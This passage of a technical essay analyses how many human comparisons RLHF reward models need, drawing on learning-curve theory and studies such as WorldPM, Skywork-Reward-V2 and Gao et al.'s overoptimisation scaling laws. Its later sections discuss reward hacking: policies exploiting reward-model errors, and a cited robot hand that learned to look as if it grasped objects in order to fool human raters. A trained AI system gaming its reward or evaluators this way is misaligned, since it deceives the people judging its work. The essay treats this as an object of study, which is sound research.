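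Another response is to stop giving each answer a single score. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) allows cycles and assumes instead that the table of choice probabilities is approximately low-rank, meaning that a few factors can roughly describe it. This can predict choices more accurately, but when preferences form a cycle, there is still no best answer to train a policy toward.

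### Rare prompts with biased answers

In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) considers labels that are unreliable on a small set of prompts. A share α of prompts is "hard", and two possible worlds have reward functions that differ only on these prompts. Using the best policy for the wrong world lowers expected reward by γ. The probability of each label differs from 50% by ε on hard prompts and is 50% on all others.

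The lower bound has a short proof. Among n random prompts, about αn are hard, and only their labels help to distinguish the worlds. Each such label contributes at most κ = 4ε·atanh(2ε) to the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two worlds' data. A standard inequality then implies that any method picks the wrong world with probability at least ¼·exp(−nακ), so in one of the worlds it loses at least

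(γ/4) · exp(−nακ).

If α = 1% and ε = 0.1, labels on hard prompts split 60:40 and κ is 0.081. The lower bound on the loss is then 11% of γ after 1,000 prompts and less than 0.01% after 10,000. By this bound, a learner needs at least 4,000 prompts to reduce the loss to 1% of γ. A majority vote over the hard prompts reaches that level with about 23,000 prompts, of which 230 are hard.

The paper's bound shrinks exponentially as data accumulate, despite the subtitle "Why the Gap Always Wins". The number of prompts needed grows as 1/(αε²) times the logarithm of the desired reduction in loss. Rare prompts and weak labels slow learning but don't prevent it. The coin-flip assumption also excludes any help from common prompts in learning about rare ones. With a linear reward, answers to common prompts would help determine the weights that apply to rare ones.

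The lower bound applies even to a learner who knows which prompts are hard, because the proof doesn't assume that the learner lacks this information. An oracle that flags the hard prompts therefore doesn't remove the barrier, contrary to what Gaikwad argues. The oracle reduces the number of labels from 23,000 to 230 because the learner can skip the other prompts, but the learner must still draw just as many prompts to find the hard ones.

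A more serious problem is that, under the paper's definition of "biased", two worlds with different correct answers can produce the same distribution of labels. Labels favour the truly better answer 60% of the time in the first world and 40% of the time in the second. If A is better in the first world and B in the second, A wins 60% of comparisons in both. The majority vote therefore can't distinguish the worlds, and if the stakes are equal, every method loses at least γ/2 in one of them, however many labels it has.

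The proof instead compares a world in which A wins 60% of comparisons with one in which A wins 40%. The labels are right 60% of the time in both worlds, so the errors are ordinary noise. The formula therefore applies to rare prompts with noisy labels. Systematic bias is worse because more labels from the same people can't correct it. The learner needs independent evidence about which answer is better, such as checking a sample of hard prompts against known facts.

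## Do these limits describe the reward models of language models?

The solvable models assume that the features are Gaussian or at least independent, that the student can represent the labeller's reward, that every comparison is a fresh draw, and that the student starts with only a simple prior. Reward models built from language models violate all four assumptions to some degree. Pretraining probably changes the predictions most, because it makes the number of unknowns unclear.

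### Do the features have to be Gaussian?

A linear reward uses a difference vector x only through weighted sums ⟨v, x⟩. Each sum can combine thousands of features, so by the central limit theorem it is often close to Gaussian even when the individual features are not. Learning curves then depend only on the features' means and covariances, a property called Gaussian universality.

Barbier and colleagues proved their free-entropy formula for independent features of almost any distribution, which makes it one case of universality. Hu and Lu proved in 2020 that, under some conditions, universality also holds for random features, which are the outputs of a network layer with untrained random weights. Montanari and Saeed extended this in 2022 to other features and losses, provided that the relevant weighted sums of the features are close to Gaussian. No theorem of this kind seems to cover the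 hidden states of a trained language model, whose weighted sums could fail to be close to Gaussian in at least two ways.

A few features may dominate the reward. If a labeller cares only whether an answer is a refusal, the score difference between two answers takes just three values, however many features the network has. Every pair is then either an exact tie or a clear preference, whereas Gaussian score differences produce many near-ties.

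The dataset may also mix very different kinds of pairs. Suppose one pair in ten has a difference vector ten times as long as the others, perhaps because two dissimilar models wrote its answers. The adding-up rule then needs three times as many error-free comparisons as it would for Gaussian vectors with the same covariance, because the long vectors cause most of the sideways drift.

### How many unknowns does a reward model have?

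A linear head on 4,096 frozen features, fitted to 100,000 comparisons, has a sample ratio α of about 24. For a Bradley-Terry labeller whose score differences have a standard deviation of one, the equations for independent features predict that the best possible student misorders about 14% of new pairs. Liu and colleagues list 8,192 features for the larger LLaMA 70B, which would halve α.

Developers usually train the whole network, and applying these limits to its total number of weights predicts far too many errors. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 26 million pairs, or 0.003 comparisons per parameter. At that ratio, a linear student with unrelated weights would misorder 49% of pairs even if every label were correct. The model gets 96% right on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The comparisons contain at most 0.003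 bits per parameter, which is too little to determine the weights, but they only need to adjust a network that already represents much of what distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

Effective dimension is a better measure of the number of unknowns. It counts each direction in feature space by the fraction of the student's initial uncertainty along it that the data remove. A direction counts almost fully after a few comparisons if answers differ a lot along it, but counts for little if they hardly differ. The total can't exceed the number of comparisons, even for a network with billions of weights.

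The next table shows the effect for 4,096 Gaussian features and the same Bradley-Terry labeller. In the middle columns, the variance along the i-th principal direction is proportional to 1/i, and the weights on all directions have the same prior variance. The last column assumes equal variance along every principal direction. The values come from approximate solutions to the Bayes-optimal equations.

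| Comparisons | Effective dimension, decaying variances | Error on new pairs, decaying variances | Error on new pairs, equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 110 | 28% | 44% |
| 10,000 | 640 | 20% | 31% |
| 100,000 | 2,300 | 11% | 14% |

When the variances decay, the student quickly learns the directions that contribute most to ordinary score differences. The remaining directions matter little for predicting new comparisons from the same source, but a policy trained on the reward may later move along them.

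Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, argue that limited prompt diversity confines real features to a low-dimensional part of the space. They assume that the part of any feature vector outside the directions covered by n training prompts shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. Under this assumption, they bound the trained policy's loss at order 1/√n, and they call this bound dimension-free. However, the learner sees the true rewards on its training prompts, so n is not the number of comparisons. The simulations also use only 24 and 32 dimensions.

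The constant still depends on the dimension, however, because it contains the inverse of the smallest positive eigenvalue of the feature covariance. If the features have bounded length and span k directions, this eigenvalue is at most proportional to 1/k. The bound is therefore at least of order √(k/n), the same form as the √(d/n) rate of Zhu and colleagues with k in place of d, so the paper's assumption helps when k is much smaller than d.

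### Pretraining and repeated prompts

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how much the need for new comparisons falls when a model has already been trained on preferences. They trained language models on pairs of answers from the forum StackExchange, using readers' votes to decide which answer was better. They then fine-tuned both these models and models without forum training on three smaller preference datasets. The table gives the percentage accuracy of their 72-billion-parameter model without and with forum training.

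| Fine-tuning comparisons | Code | Mathematics | Human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 60.8 → 69.3 | 69.9 → 77.2 | 64.8 → 66.7 |
| 100,000 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 65.1 → 66.9 |
| 800,000 | 72.2 → 73.5 | 79.4 → 83.0 | 68.1 → 68.9 |

On all three tests, 7,000 comparisons after forum training gave better results than 100,000 without it. The datasets differ in quality as well as size, so these results don't show exactly how many comparisons forum training can replace. But the benefit of forum training is usually largest for the smallest dataset, as one would expect from a better prior.

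Much of this knowledge also transfers between subjects. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board alone. It matched 62.9% of human picks in general conversations, while a model trained on the whole forum matched 62.8%. A student with independent features for each subject would have learned nothing about general conversations from the mathematics board.

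Real comparisons aren't independent either. One experiment described below uses 300,000 comparisons but only 1,000 prompts. If answers to the same prompt differ in only a few directions, further pairs from that prompt mostly reduce label noise and reveal little about other prompts. In that case, the student has less useful data for predicting preferences on new prompts than α indicates.

### What do measured learning curves look like?

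*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports a teacher-student experiment with neural networks. A 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model took the place of the human labeller, and smaller reward models learned from its choices, which contained no noise.

Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size had a loss close to that of guessing. Above that, they all improved with more data, and larger models generally improved faster. Models with many more parameters did not need substantially fewer comparisons to start improving, which is further evidence against using the parameter count as d.

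The delay doesn't match the linear theory, which predicts that with 2,000 error-free comparisons and 4,096 independent features, the best student would already order 68% of new pairs correctly. The networks may first have had to find suitable features, which can create a threshold. Gao and colleagues found that four passes over the data gave the same gold score as one, while four times as much data gave a substantially higher score. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the networks were trained for too few steps. They also warn that the lack of dependence on model size contradicts other internal findings, so it could be an artefact of their setup.

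The much larger study by Wang and colleagues used about 15 million StackExchange pairs and models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. The curves depended on what the tests measured:

- On tests with deliberately flawed answers, such as fluent answers that contain factual errors, the loss fell as a power of the number of pairs for every model size.
- On questions with checkable answers, only the 72-billion model improved across all tests. The 7-billion model got worse on some of the hardest ones.
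- On tests of subjective preference, the loss soon stopped falling or even rose, at every model size.

The last result probably occurred because forum voters and test labellers want different things. As training went on, the models relied less on length and formatting, while some test labellers still favoured longer answers. If the training and test rewards are both linear and have a cosine of 0.8, even a perfectly learned training reward orders 20% of pairs differently from the test reward, and more forum data can't reduce that error.

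When the models chose the best of 256 answers, the best amount of training also depended on the judge. On Alpaca Eval, whose judge tends to favour longer answers, the 72-billion-parameter model did best after 0.6 million pairs. On Arena Hard, whose instructions call for concise answers, results kept improving until 10 million pairs.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that label quality can determine whether more data helps. They started from public preference datasets and used human annotators and language models to check, filter and correct the labels. In an early version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not raise the average test score above that of the initial model. Adding curated pairs kept raising the score. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 290,000 curated pairs beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

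Labels that consistently favored the wrong things, or that repeated information the model already had, would explain the flat curve better than random mistakes would. Even if a quarter of the 12 million labels had been flipped at random, they could still have carried up to 2.3 million bits. Reversing the labels of many discarded pairs and adding them back improved the scores, which suggests that those labels were wrong more often than right. Labels that are wrong 80% of the time are as informative as labels that are right 80% of the time, if the developer knows to reverse them.

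### A jump in the curve isn't necessarily a phase transition

Wang and colleagues did find a jump in one of these studies. The training loss of their 72-billion-parameter model dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs, and the gradient spiked at the same moment. They call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had found a more general representation of preferences.

The drop came during a single pass over the data, so the number of pairs seen and the number of training steps grew together. At 10,000 pairs per step, 12.6 million pairs correspond to about step 1,260 of 1,500. The drop may have depended on the amount of data or on the number of steps. In the earlier AMP example with 15,500 comparisons, the overlap also rose slowly and then quickly reached 1, although the data never changed. A brief gradient spike could equally be a sign of unstable optimisation that happened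 to produce a good result.

To see a statistical threshold, a researcher would instead have to train a separate model fully at each dataset size. The dataset size at which the jump occurs should then grow in proportion to the number of unknowns, and the jump should become steeper as that number grows. A researcher can't test either prediction from a single drop in one model's training loss.

The way researchers score a model can also make smooth progress look like a jump. If a reward model's accuracy on individual pairs rises steadily from 60% to 95%, its chance of getting ten independent pairs right in a row rises from 0.6% to 60%, with most of the increase near the end. Averages can also hide sudden changes. Early in forum training, the models already got 82% of pairs right when the better answer was the longer one, but only 57% when it was the shorter one. Accuracy on the first group then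 stayed roughly level, while accuracy on the second rose gradually, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pairs.

### How often do people agree?

A reward model's accuracy gives a lower bound on how predictable human choices are. One experimental Skywork model, trained on the 26 million curated pairs plus corrected ones, matched 79.8% of the choices that users made in Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing language models. If none of the test conversations were in its training data, people choose the more popular answer at least that often. Two random users would then agree on at least 68% of pairs, and on more if some pairs are clearer than others. For a Bradley-Terry population with Gaussian score differences, 80% accuracy would mean 73% agreement.

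These users are more consistent than the labeller in most of the earlier calculations, who was right 67% of the time. The next table shows how consistency changes the number of comparisons the Bayes-optimal student needs to misorder only 5% of new pairs, for linear rewards with 4,096 independent Gaussian features.

| Two labellers agree | One labeller picks the better answer | Comparisons per feature | Comparisons for 4,096 features |
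|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 67% | 190 | 780,000 |
| 73% | 80% | 53 | 220,000 |
| 85% | 89% | 23 | 94,000 |
| 100% | 100% | 9 | 37,000 |

Raising agreement from 59% to 73% reduces the number of comparisons needed by a factor of more than three. An accuracy of 80% is still well below the roughly 96% that a jump requires. The Arena result doesn't rule out reaching 96%, since a better model might predict people more accurately.

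Giving annotators more information and better tools can make their labels more useful. Liu, Zeng and colleagues gave annotators different amounts of help and trained a reward model on each set of labels. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average test score from 71.0 to 71.4. The score reached 72.1 when annotators also had notes on what the user probably wanted, and 74.2 when they followed a full protocol with search engines and other tools. Each condition used different but similar pairs of answers, and models trained on those sets of pairs before the experiment differed by at most 0.6 points.

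High agreement doesn't mean that labels are correct, because people can make the same mistake. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes a robot hand, trained on human judgements of flat images, that learned to move between the camera and the object, where it appeared to be grasping the object. The paper also cites a study in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries. As with the biased labels in the previous section, collecting more comparisons doesn't correct such mistakes.

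### What does the remaining error cost?

In the linear Gaussian model, a small error in the reward costs little. Suppose a developer optimises the learned reward but keeps the policy within a Kullback-Leibler divergence K of the original model. The best such policy raises the true reward by

gain = ρ · σ · √(2K),

where ρ is the overlap and σ is the standard deviation of the true reward among the original model's answers. A reward that misorders 5% of pairs loses about 1% of the possible gain, and one that misorders 20% loses about 19%.

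The loss can be far larger when the mistakes are concentrated in rare answers. Suppose the learned reward is exact except on one answer in a million, perhaps those in some odd format, which it scores 20 points too high. If the true rewards have a standard deviation of one, the overlap is still 0.9998, and only about one random pair in a million is misordered. But a policy that follows the usual exponential formula with β = 1 multiplies the probability of these answers by about e²⁰ before rescaling. They end up with 99.7% of the total probability, and if their true quality is average, nearly all of the gain disappears. A training set of 100,000 random pairs would have only an 18% chance of containing any of these answers.

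A divergence limit reduces this risk. If the misjudged answers have total probability δ under the original model, a policy within divergence K can give them a probability of at most

(K + ln 2) / ln(1/δ).

For one answer in a million, this is 41% at K = 5 and 12% at K = 1. Choosing the best of n samples is safer in this example when n is well below a million, because 1,000 samples contain such an answer only 0.1% of the time. The pessimistic policies described earlier are another safeguard.

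Held-out accuracy on ordinary pairs can't reveal such mistakes. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that as open reward models' RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, their scores on other tests, including choosing the best of many answers, did not consistently improve. Gao and colleagues found only weak evidence that reward models with the same held-out loss are equally robust to optimisation regardless of their size and amount of training data.

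### Measuring overoptimisation

Overoptimisation means that the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Because Gao and colleagues had a gold reward model, they could measure both. With d now standing for the square root of the divergence, they found that the gold reward followed

- d·(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling, and
- d·(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the reward model and its training data. The first curve peaks at d = a/2b and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. The second returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000.

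More comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced the later decline, but Gao and colleagues found no simple law for how a and b depend on the amount of data. Penalising divergence during reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping earlier, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

The fall in gold reward must come from a reward model that departs from the Bayes-optimal one, because its assumptions are wrong or because it reports a single best fit instead of an average. Limited data alone doesn't explain the fall. A Bayes-optimal student scores each answer by its expected true reward given the comparisons, so for any policy it chooses using those data, the expected true reward equals the expected score. A policy with a higher score therefore has a higher true reward on average. With little data, the scores would be close together and the gains small,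 but further optimisation wouldn't lower the expected true reward.

Gao and colleagues reach a related conclusion from a simpler model, in which the learned reward is the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise. In this model, selecting for high learned reward still raises the true reward, but by less than it raises the learned reward. They infer that something other than such noise must contribute to the decline in true reward.

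Methods without a separate reward model show a similar pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold reward. The formula has half the error of a curve that is quadratic in the divergence, but a curve that is quadratic in the square root of the divergence fits about as well as the formula, so the data don't show which of the two is correct.

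In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs labelled by a gold model, with either 0% or 25% label noise. With some of these models, the gold reward showed the usual rise and fall as n, the number of answers to choose from, grew. Others conflicted with the gold reward from the start. The paper proposes using a sample of true scores to find the best n, or to choose less greedily among the n answers.

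The paper also presents a theorem, false as stated, that the curve under best-of-n sampling turns at most once for any bounded true reward. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers between the 50th and 80th percentiles of the learned reward and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. The expected true reward is then 0.30 at n = 1, 0.39 at n = 2, 0.03 at n = 25 and 0.63 at n = 1,000, so the curve turns twice. The curve is guaranteed to turn at most once if the average true reward rises and then falls as the learned reward increases. Without such a condition, a peak at small n doesn't rule out a later rise at large n.

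### How far can a given dataset take the policy?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, study how the gain depends on both the divergence K and the number of comparisons M. In their model, every possible answer has its own independent Gaussian reward, and a share p of all answers is suitable for any given prompt. They prove that no policy can gain more than

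σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

K imposes the same limit as in the linear model, √(2K). The other limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons give the student no information about any other answer, and the best of 2pM independent Gaussian rewards is about σ√(2 ln(2pM)) above average. Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons that achieves this growth up to a constant factor, with or without Bradley-Terry noise.

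They recommend increasing K in step with ln(pM). With 300,000 comparisons, if one in a thousand answers to each prompt is suitable, the data limit corresponds to a divergence of about 6.4, roughly that of picking the best of 1,600 samples. A larger K doesn't raise the bound, but the bound doesn't predict a decline either.

The experiments used 1,000 prompts with 600 answers each. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labeled up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on these labels. A gain proportional to √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, fitted the results with an R² of 97% to 99%, better than linear or square-root growth in every setting. If this law holds, going from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the gain by only about 3%.

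The good fit doesn't show that answers have unrelated rewards, which would make it impossible to learn anything about an answer no labeller had seen. Linear and √M growth are weak alternatives because neither levels off. A linear reward also predicts a gain that levels off, because the gain is proportional to the overlap ρ. In the earlier example with decaying variances, ρ rises from 0.64 at 1,000 comparisons to 0.94 at 100,000, while √(ln M) rises by 29%. The two explanations differ most at large divergences. If rewards are unrelated, the number of comparisons caps the gain however large K becomes. If the reward is linear and the student has learned it well, the gain keeps growing as √K as long as the linear model holds, even on answers far from any that labellers compared.
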